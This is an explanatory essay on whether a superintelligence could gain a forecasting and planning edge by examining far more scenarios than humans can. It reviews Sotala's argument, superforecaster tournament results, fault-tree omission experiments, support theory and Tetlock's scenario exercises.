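# Whether a superintelligence could gain an advantage by considering far more scenarios than humans can

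## The claim and the argument from limited human attention

Forecasting means estimating what will happen, usually as a probability, and planning means choosing actions based on such estimates. Both require imagining ways events could go, and people can hold only a few of these in mind at a time. Some argue that an AI need not share this limit. On this view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could examine vastly more possible futures than people do, including unlikely ones that people neglect, and so predict and plan better.

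A scenario, in what follows, is one specific way events could unfold, described closely enough that a forecaster can give it a probability. "The government falls in March after its smaller partner walks out over the budget" is a scenario, but "political trouble" is too vague to be one. The scenario space of a question is the set of all scenarios that bear on it, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Many of these are individually very unlikely, and together they form the tail. A forecaster who dismisses two hundred mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of one in a thousand, ignores outcomes with a combined probability of 20%. How often real questions have this much probability in the tail is an empirical matter.

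The claim also treats several separate abilities as one. An AI could be good at thinking up scenarios but poor at judging how likely each one is. It could also judge each one well but combine those estimates badly. Even a correct overall probability is of little use to someone who cannot act on it.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers grade probability forecasts with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it occurs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

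Studies use two versions of this score. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) add the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its not happening, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. The 90% forecast then scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, the scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.25 is therefore very good on this scale, but on the other it is what a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* confuses the two versions. It writes out the two-part sum for a 60% forecast that came true but gives the answer as 0.16, which is the value of one part, instead of 0.32.

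The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, here with the sign reversed so that lower is better. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't occur has given 1% to the actual outcome, and scores −ln(0.01) = 4.6. At 99.9%, the score is 6.9. The Brier scores for these two errors are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998 on the 0-to-1 scale). The choice of rule matters a good deal for unlikely scenarios, because the penalty for wrongly putting a scenario at almost zero is bounded under the Brier rule but can grow without limit under the logarithmic rule. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

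### Sotala's argument

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) set out the case for a predictive advantage in some detail, as part of a broader study of how far AI could surpass human ability. The journal *Physica Scripta* published the paper in 2017.

The argument starts from how small human mental simulations are. In *Sources of Power*, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experienced people decide under pressure. When a situation is unfamiliar, they often imagine it unfolding over a few steps and check whether the result looks right. According to an excerpt from the book on Bookmate, such a simulation can have "a maximum of three moving parts" and must finish within six steps. Sotala renders this as about three causal factors and six transitions. Klein attributes the limit to working memory, which holds the few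 things a person is thinking about at the moment.

In one of Klein's cases, an economist working within the limit used three variables (inflation, unemployment and the rate of foreign exchange) to predict in outline how Poland would respond to the switch from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment and built no simulation. The economist expected unemployment to climb from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had promised to be. Sotala suggests that adding one more variable, the government's caution, might have made the next version considerably more accurate.

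The figures of three and six are less certain than they look. Collins (2019), in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of the book, points out that Klein's evidence comes from interviews and observation, not experiments. He also finds it hard to take the Polish case seriously when so many similar economic predictions have been wrong. Experiments do support the general idea. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning (2026)* reports tests of planning in a grid world and of physical reasoning, in which people's behaviour fitted an account where they simulate a much reduced version of the scene. A more serious reservation is that these limits apply to people thinking without aids. Klein notes that people stretch them by treating several steps as one unit, writing things down and drawing diagrams, and human institutions already run computer models with thousands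 of variables. A superintelligence would have to outperform those institutions, and Klein's interviews don't show what their limits are.

Sotala moves from the size of mental simulations to people who forecast unusually well. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held a tournament in which competing groups assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes the winning entry, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. Sotala says that a central part of the superforecasters' technique was to consider and weigh many factors that might make a prediction come true or false, and he illustrates this with an example from *Superforecasting*,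 Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner.

The question was whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. A positive result would suggest that Israel had killed him. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, started by asking what it would take for the answer to be yes, rather than whether Israel would have done such a thing. Polonium decays quickly, so he first read up on the testing and concluded that a laboratory could still detect it after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there. Israel could have poisoned Arafat, but so could Arafat's Palestinian enemies, and some faction could have contaminated the body after his death to frame Israel. Flack also noticed that two European teams were doing tests, and that a positive result from either would make the answer yes.

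To estimate the probability of an outcome, a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the conditions within each separate route to it, then adds the results. The Israeli route required Israel to have access to polonium, enough desire to see Arafat dead to take a large risk, and the means to get the poison into him. Each condition that might fail lowers the probability of that route. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster considers only this route and answers 15%. Another agrees about Israel but adds 5% for Palestinian enemies and 5% for later contamination, and so answers 25%. If the figures for the listed routes are sound, leaving out a route to "yes" always makes the estimate for "yes" too low.

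Sotala then asks what an AI could do with the same procedure. It could draw on its general knowledge to list possible causes, research each one in a separate process, and combine the findings in a main process. Human forecasters investigating a subquestion have to keep the larger question in mind and keep judging whether the detour is worth the time. An AI with several parallel streams of attention would have less trouble with this. Sotala sketches how it might work by modifying LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which pieces of the current situation compete for attention and one wins. In the modified version, every piece that passes some threshold gets its own stream. On the question of whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014, one stream might look into Saudi finances and another into what was driving the oil price. Both would add their findings to a shared memory,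 and a supervising stream would divide the computing resources between them.

The last step is to combine the factors into a forecast. A superforecaster who worked on that Saudi question listed the kingdom's large reserves, its need for money to pay for social spending, and the possibility that its rulers thought cuts would be futile, and concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." The Saudis did not back the cuts. But such a feeling is hard to check or correct, and Sotala expects that an AI could build an explicit model in which the factors affect one another by stated rules, so that it could find out afterwards which rule was wrong. This would be an advantage, but a somewhat different one from considering more factors, since a model with only five factors can also be explicit. He also warns against treating working memory like computer memory, because differences in people's working memory may come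 from how well they tell relevant from irrelevant information, which extra storage would not improve.

### The evidence from the tournament

Sotala's main numbers are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale. At the end of the tournament's first year, superforecasters had a score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants. Kokotajlo notes that a forecaster who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.32. By the same calculation, 0.37 corresponds to being about 75% sure and right that often, and 0.25 to about 85%. Over all four years, superforecasters' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters' forecasts 100 days ahead.

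The first-year gap may partly reflect luck, because the project chose its superforecasters, the top 2%, for their accuracy that year. If luck had been the main reason for their scores, they would have fallen back towards the average afterwards. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not, two years in a row, and Kokotajlo estimates that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. So their skill was real, but their second-year scores also reflect the influence of their teammates, because by then the top 60 performers were working together in five elite teams.

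Mellers and colleagues break the second-year scores down by when in the life of a question people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
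| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These figures correct a detail in Sotala's account, which says the superforecasters improved to 0.07 "by the end of the second year". The 0.07 is their average in the last week before a question closed, when events had often made the answer fairly plain, and is not a measure of improvement from one year to the next. The superforecasters' first-week score (0.25) was almost the same as the last-week score of untrained individuals (0.26). Whatever the superforecasters did differently therefore gave them about as much accuracy as ordinary forecasters gained from the news that reached them between the opening of a question and its final week.

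Sotala's other evidence is the benefit of working in teams. He treats teamwork as a human version of parallel attention, because members can pursue different angles and share what they find. In the last week of a question, team members beat individuals with the same training by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and by 0.08 to 0.10 in the second. (Sotala gives 0.02 to 0.08 for the second year, but that range matches the first week of questions.) He argues that human teams waste much of their potential because every member has to read the same background material and can share knowledge only at the speed of reading and writing, and that an AI with parallel streams of attention could therefore go further.

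That is plausible, but teams did several things. Mellers and colleagues credit members who gathered and shared information, encouraged one another and discussed the issues. They also found that people who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2 in both years). Some of this is parallel search, but encouragement isn't, and an AI would presumably not benefit from it.

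Sotala also repeats a well-known claim that superforecasters outperformed professional analysts with access to classified information. In the revised manuscript, Sotala cautions that the intelligence agencies have published no official figures and that the claim goes back to a newspaper column in which an unnamed participant put the margin at about 30%.

### From a few more factors to millions

These results are little evidence about a machine that examines millions of scenarios, mainly because the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than the other participants did. Sotala infers this from the fact that at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on the tournament and had many questions to get through. He sees it as good news for AI, because if modest additions can triple the horizon of a forecast, then better prediction does not require an exponentially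 growing number of variables.

The tournament gives little support to the claim about vast exploration, though, because it covers only the range from a very few factors to somewhat more than a few. Accuracy may well have risen with breadth over that range, but no human forecaster went far beyond it, and the scores are consistent with accuracy either continuing to rise or levelling off after the tenth factor. Even the rise within that range is inferred from hours worked, since Sotala has no count of the factors that anyone considered.

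It is also uncertain how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from considering more scenarios. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that accuracy was associated with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and teamwork. Kokotajlo adds the time people spent deliberating and updating. Someone who knows more about Palestinian politics will list more routes to a positive polonium test and also judge each route better, so these correlations can't show how much each contributes to accuracy. Of the taught principles that trained forecasters reported using, only comparison classes (looking at how often similar things had happened before) was associated with significantly better forecasts. Training in how to generate more futures also helped, but less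 than training in probability did.

The Arafat case has the same ambiguity. Flack's list of culprits is memorable, but Kokotajlo cites the case to show that forecasters should not replace the question they face with an easier one. Someone who asks "would Israel do it?" has made that mistake before listing any scenarios. Flack's list also had only three entries, which a well-informed person could have produced in an afternoon.

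This evidence covers almost no very unlikely events. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay somewhere between 10% and 90%, so superforecasters never had to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event. Very unlikely scenarios can still matter as minor routes to an outcome of middling probability, but the tournament results don't show how much they contributed. Sotala says that superforecasters took care over whether a probability was 3% or 4%, and that their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 5%. Sotala argues that an AI that integrated more possibilities might make even finer distinctions. Kokotajlo notes that the loss may have appeared only with rounding to the nearest 10%, which would weaken the point. A forecaster can also get a precise number from a good base rate (how often such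 events have happened in comparable cases) without listing scenarios.

Klein's work raises a further difficulty, because his experts did well while considering very few options. Collins reports that fireground commanders recognised the type of situation and chose the first workable response in around 80% of the decisions that Klein's team examined. Novices, by contrast, had to compare alternatives. Sotala accepts this finding and expects AI to resemble the experts in part. He observes in his revised manuscript that there is no advantage in using more data than a correct decision needs. An AI that had learned which few considerations matter would then have less reason to explore millions of scenarios, at least in familiar situations. The argument for considering many scenarios is stronger where experience is limited and recognition fails.

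Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Sotala quotes at length, doubts that extra computation can improve forecasts very far ahead. He argues that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead a forecast reaches, until it outweighs anything more computation could add. Reducing that uncertainty takes exponentially more computation, so he concludes that there is a limit to how intelligently anything can decide.

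Sotala's estimate became more cautious in the revised manuscript, where he calls the size of the predictive edge "unclear" and concludes only that an AI able to take in more of the world's complexity may have an edge "at least in some domains". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and much weaker than the claim that a superintelligence would gain a large advantage from considering far more scenarios.

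### Better predictions and better plans

The argument tends to treat better planning and better prediction as a single advantage. Sotala's revised manuscript does so deliberately. It adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and treats this as a matter of learning to predict which actions will serve those goals. On that definition, a better planner is a better predictor. But the predictions a planner needs differ from those scored in forecasting tournaments.

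Suppose a manufacturer relies on a single supplier. A second supplier would cost 1 million a year, and a failure of the first with no backup would cost 100 million. Ignoring everything else, the backup is worth having if the yearly chance of failure is above 1%. If the true chance is 15% and the company believes it is 5%, the error worsens its forecasting score by 0.01 on average on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, but the company still correctly pays for the backup. If the true chance is 2% and the company believes it is 0.5%, because nobody thought of a few odd ways in which the supplier could fail, the error worsens the score by only about 0.0002 on average, too little for any forecasting tournament to detect. Yet the company now goes without the backup and loses money on average. Neglected scenarios can therefore matter a great deal to a plan while barely affecting a forecaster's score, and a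 large improvement in forecasting can leave every decision unchanged.

Conversely, someone can plan well without being able to predict much, as when a poker player makes a good bet without knowing the next card. Sotala cites Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who describe poker and warfare as fields where outcomes are highly uncertain but the best moves reliably improve the chances of success.

Sotala thinks it is surely impossible for anyone, including an AI, to make a single plan that accounts for every possibility. He grants that an AI might fail to foresee some very rare events, but he thinks it could then gain an advantage by predicting people's reactions better than its rivals. Similarly, strong players of most games cannot compute a winning strategy from the first move, and they win by responding better as the position changes. An AI that beat its opponents this way would succeed by learning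 and reacting quickly. It would need a good response to the scenario that occurred, and could leave most of the others unexamined.

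## What people leave out, and what happens when they consider more

The argument that a machine could gain an advantage by considering more scenarios depends on the assumptions that people overlook possibilities that have a noticeable probability, and that they would forecast better if they considered them. There is strong evidence that people overlook a lot. But prompting people to consider more possibilities has improved their forecasts in some studies and worsened them in others.

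### Missing branches in a fault tree

Engineers often draw a fault tree, a branching diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used these diagrams to test how well people allow for causes they haven't been shown. Their example was a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch, "all other problems", was a catch-all, a single probability for everything not listed separately.

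*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the main experiment. Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for, and the estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions said that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the diagram had a catch-all.

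People who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' probability to the catch-all. The researchers could check this by comparing the shortened trees with the full one. They also repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share of those branches on the full tree | Catch-all on the full tree | Catch-all needed on the short tree | Catch-all given |
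|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 53.3% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 38.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students assigned only about 16% of the missing probability to the catch-all, and the other group assigned 28%. They gave the rest to the branches still on the page. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%, although the students with the short tree had no extra information about batteries.

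Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all category, against 16% for students with the same short tree. But the groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the short one), and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing probability. Mechanics who saw the ignition branch gave it 25% of all failures. Those who didn't see it presumably knew just as well that ignition systems fail, so they failed to recall it when they needed it rather than lacking the knowledge.

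Some of the students may have left little for the catch-all because they reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the important causes. This explanation works less well for the mechanics, who already knew the common causes.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. The omissions therefore affected how likely people thought the failure was, as well as how they divided it among causes.

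Adding detail within the branches made little difference, because people could judge a branch about as well from its name as from a full list of its contents. But when the researchers presented the same problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to them. So naming a forgotten category corrected a large error, while splitting one that people already had in mind mostly changed how much weight they gave it.

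### Lists of reactor accidents

In the 1970s, analysts couldn't estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown by counting past cases, the way they could for cars that fail to start, because the technology was too new and meltdowns were too rare. They had to work it out from the ways an accident could happen, and leaving one out would make the estimate too low.

A fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed how much a single omission can matter. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems, but the electrical cables that controlled them ran close together, and the fire damaged all five. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables systems meant to back each other up. As an invented example, suppose each of five systems fails on one occasion in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in ten billion occasions.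 If there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fire that disables them all, the true risk is about a million times the one calculated without the fire. To correct this estimate, the forecaster needs to add only the fire, not a vast number of unlikely scenarios.

Slovic and colleagues list other kinds of omission. Analysts underrated human error, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misread what the reactor was doing. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

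In 1976, the physicist John Holdren argued that a nuclear plant is so complex that the chance of a serious error in its safety analysis is large enough to make a tiny calculated probability meaningless. Suppose analysts calculate a risk of one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something that would make the true risk one in a thousand. That possibility alone adds one in a hundred thousand (0.01 × 0.001) to the annual risk, ten times the figure they calculated. A more thorough search would make such a mistake less likely, but the analysts would still need to estimate the chance that they had missed something.

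The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study gave uncertainty ranges for its figures. A review committee wrote in 1978, "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it attributed this partly to poor data and statistics. Slovic and colleagues note that the study set its ranges using a procedure known to produce overconfidence. When experimenters ask people for a range that has a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%.

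Sometimes a count of past failures can replace a list of possible causes. About one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for new dams. That base rate includes failures from any cause, even those no engineer had thought of. It is less useful for a dam that differs a lot from earlier ones, and there was no comparable record for reactor meltdowns.

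### Describing an event in parts

Leaving out possible failures makes an estimate of risk too low, but listing more of them can also make it too high. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to show that nuclear waste is safe in a bed of salt by going through the unlikely ways it could escape. The audience may leave more worried than before because they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

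Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In probability theory, an event has the same probability however you describe it. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that an event usually seems more probable when its description spells out its parts. Spelling out the parts, which they called "unpacking", can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it draws attention to ones they already knew about.

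The theory puts this in a formula. A person judging hypothesis H against its alternative A weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each, which Tversky and Koehler called its support, s. The judged probability is then

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Unpacking H into its parts can raise s(H), and so the judged probability of H. Unpacking A has the opposite effect.

Suppose three equally strong candidates, Anna, Ben and Clara, are running for a post, and each has a support of 2 when mentioned by name. Ben and Clara together should then have a support of 4. But someone who is thinking about Anna and lumps the other two together as "somebody else" gives them a joint support of only 3, and so judges Anna's chance to be 2/(2 + 3) = 40%. People who consider Ben or Clara in the same way also answer 40%, so the three chances sum to 120%. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity,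 because the whole gets less probability than its parts do when people judge them separately.

The chance that "somebody else" wins is 3/(3 + 2) = 60%, which brings the total with Anna's 40% to 100%. The theory also predicts that judgments of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, and that the total exceeds 100% only when there are three or more outcomes. If the question names both rivals, their combined chance rises to 4/(4 + 2) = 67% and Anna's falls to 33%. Naming all the candidates removes the error because they are then all treated the same way.

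Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same patterns among doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. Doctors know that appendicitis is a common cause of such pain, so they seem to have made the same mistake as the mechanics.

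In a second case, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each judged the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

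The doctors erred because each looked closely at one stretch of time and gave too little weight to the rest, not because any had forgotten that a patient might live for five years. All four groups gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature. As the theory predicts, the excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students who estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay gave an average of 78%, and those who estimated the chance that he would die gave an average of 21%, for a total of 99%.

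The doctors might have assumed that they would only be asked about an outcome if it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the doctors in Tel Aviv knew that others were judging different outcomes. Tversky and Koehler tested the same objection by choosing the question at random. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

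Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it named four more serious conditions as well, 32% did. Both versions gave the same facts about the patient and said that many diagnoses were possible.

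Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. On this evidence, considering more scenarios should help when the forecaster searches equally hard for scenarios that lead to each possible answer. A person who lists ten ways for a government to fall but treats its survival as a single outcome may be less accurate than someone who made no list.

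### Unusual examples and the length of the list

In the original form of support theory, unpacking an event into parts can't lower its estimated probability, because each extra part adds some support or none. In later experiments, unpacking sometimes did lower estimates. This matters here because the scenarios people neglect are often unusual.

In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. A second group was asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which is the same event, and a third group had horses in place of tarantulas. Across the items, the average judgment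 was 56.2% with no example and 57.3% with a typical one, such as tarantulas, which a child might well hate, but 44.6% with an untypical one, such as horses.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming untypical ones lowered the estimate. They suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, based on the examples they have in mind. When someone hears "death from a disease", they think of common fatal diseases. When they hear "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", they may think of those three instead of heart disease and cancer. Reminding people of an untypical example doesn't seem to be enough to change their estimates. In the 2001 experiment, students who had just memorised a list of words that included "horses" gave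 the same estimates as everyone else.

Adding strange scenarios to a forecast could therefore make the event as a whole seem less likely, even though each added scenario should either raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. In support theory's cases, unpacking an event raised estimates partly because it reminded people of possibilities they had forgotten, such as a trial ending without a guilty verdict because of a hung jury. The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of an example depends on how likely it seems compared with the possibilities it displaces from people's minds.

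The variety of the examples matters too. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants. One question was how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Some descriptions listed varied examples ("Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city") and others listed similar ones ("Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city"), matched for how typical and how likely they were. On average across such questions, people gave higher probabilities to the descriptions with varied examples. One possible reason is that varied examples bring more of the category to mind. If so, a search that covers different kinds of scenario would be worth more than one that produces many variations on the same kind.

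The probabilities people give also depend on how many events are listed. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that they are biased towards an equal share for each event. People seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. When asked for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, they tend towards one half, as if there were two cases, but when asked which day will be hottest, they tend towards one seventh for Sunday. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study of this effect by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the effect overall but found that it depended more on context than expected.

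This bias could distort a forecast that includes the tail. Suppose a question has two main outcomes and a tail with a true combined probability of 10%, and a forecaster starts by giving every entry on a list an equal probability, then adjusts 70% of the way to the true values. If the list has three entries (the two main outcomes and "anything else"), the tail gets 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 10% = 17%. If the forecaster replaces "anything else" with eight separate scenarios, the tail makes up eight of the ten entries and gets 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. The longer list makes the forecast worse, even though the forecaster has the same knowledge and every listed scenario is a real possibility.

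The fault trees fit this account fairly well. When three branches were removed, the catch-all's share under an equal split rose only from one seventh to one quarter, far less than the missing branches required. The same bias can therefore lead people to give too little probability to unlisted scenarios and too much to unlikely ones that are listed.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports tests of what happens when experts deliberately consider more futures. It distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were less prone to overconfidence in their political predictions, so they might seem most likely to benefit from imagining a wider range of futures. Consultants sell this technique, called scenario planning, to companies as a remedy for overconfidence. Managers write a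 full story for each future, including what would cause it.

Tetlock had his political experts imagine possible outcomes in increasing detail for two topics, the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. A 2006 post on Econlib, an economics website, summarises the results. In one story, Quebec secedes and the rest of the country fragments, with the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario while Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the outcomes added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios out of hand.

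According to Tetlock, the vivid images and plausible plot of such a story make it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. Support theory describes much the same process. This process may also explain why knowledge and open-mindedness were a bad combination here. A specialist on Canada can fill a story with real grievances and politicians, which makes it more convincing, and an open-minded specialist is reluctant to reject it.

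Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't necessarily repair the forecast. In an invented example, an expert first gives a 90% chance to Canada staying together and 10% to all forms of break-up. After the exercise, the expert gives 80% to Canada staying together and a total of 78% to various break-ups. Rescaled, these become 51% and 49%. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale would have worsened from 0.01 to 0.24, about as bad as a coin toss. The problem is general because rescaling corrects the total but keeps the proportions, which the exercise had distorted.

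The finding that the exercises reduced accuracy is weaker than the finding about sums. Probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens. But a higher probability for the break-up of Canada counts as less accurate only because Canada survived, and in October 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. With only two topics, one close vote could change how accurate the method appears. An exercise that makes people expect more change will also do badly when little changes, and might do well in a period like the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

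### A randomised test of scenario training

The forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 provided a better test, with 85 scored questions in its first year. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned participants to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the year, and participants could review it later.

The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, which lay out possible events as branches. It also warned them against predicting too much change, building incoherent scenarios, and letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to more than 1. It therefore addressed the main errors in Tetlock's exercises. The probability course taught people to check how often similar events had happened (the base rate), to average the estimates of models,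 polls and expert panels, and to beware of overconfidence.

In the first year, forecasters given scenario training were more accurate than those given no training (t = 3.25), and those given probability training were more accurate than those given scenario training (t = 2.23, p = 0.026). The usual conversion from these test statistics puts the advantages at about 0.20 and 0.14 standard deviations, which is small but respectable for 45 minutes of instruction. Both advantages remained after the researchers controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

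Mellers and colleagues also give Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale for three stages in the life of a question. They report them separately for people who worked alone, people who worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts, and people in teams. Averaging the three groups with equal weight gives the following:

| First-year training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
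| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when it achieved about 70% of the gain from probability training. After that, people with scenario training did hardly better than people with no training. One would expect this if listing possibilities helps mainly while little is known, and if news later draws everyone's attention to the possibilities that matter. However, the differences are small, and these raw scores don't correct for participants choosing which questions to answer. Mellers and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit faded in this way.

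The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from imagining more futures, because the same course also warned people against the errors that this invites, and no group received only one of these lessons. Any course that made people take the task more seriously might have produced some of the gain. The researchers also didn't test the scenario course again, because in the second year they kept only the most effective methods.

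Even so, the result conflicts with what Tetlock's exercises suggest. The warning about sums may explain part of the difference, but the form of the questions probably matters too. Most tournament questions had two outcomes, and participants gave only the probability that the event would happen, so their probabilities for "yes" and "no" automatically summed to 100%. Tetlock's experts faced several outcomes and could raise the probability of each in turn, so their totals could exceed 100%. Tournament participants also saw their Brier scores as questions closed, so anyone who gave high probabilities to imaginative stories would have seen the effect on their scores.

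The tournament also confirmed that people neglect possibilities in real forecasts. Participants who gave a forecast of 100% during the first fifth of the time a question was open had ruled out every route to the other outcome, but they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of updating, but an early forecast of 100% was already too high when the participant made it. A scenario that gave some of these people a reason to say 90% would have helped them, even if they had misjudged the scenario's probability.

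### Human errors and errors of listing

A machine could avoid some of these failures fairly easily. Software can make probabilities add up to 100% and apply the same checklist of causes to every question, so that it doesn't forget the ignition system because a diagram left it out. It can also search as hard for routes to "no" as for routes to "yes". People can do all this with written procedures, but they often don't. The influence of vividness is harder to rule out, because an AI that learned from human writing has learned from people who write more about dramatic events than about dull ones. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people.

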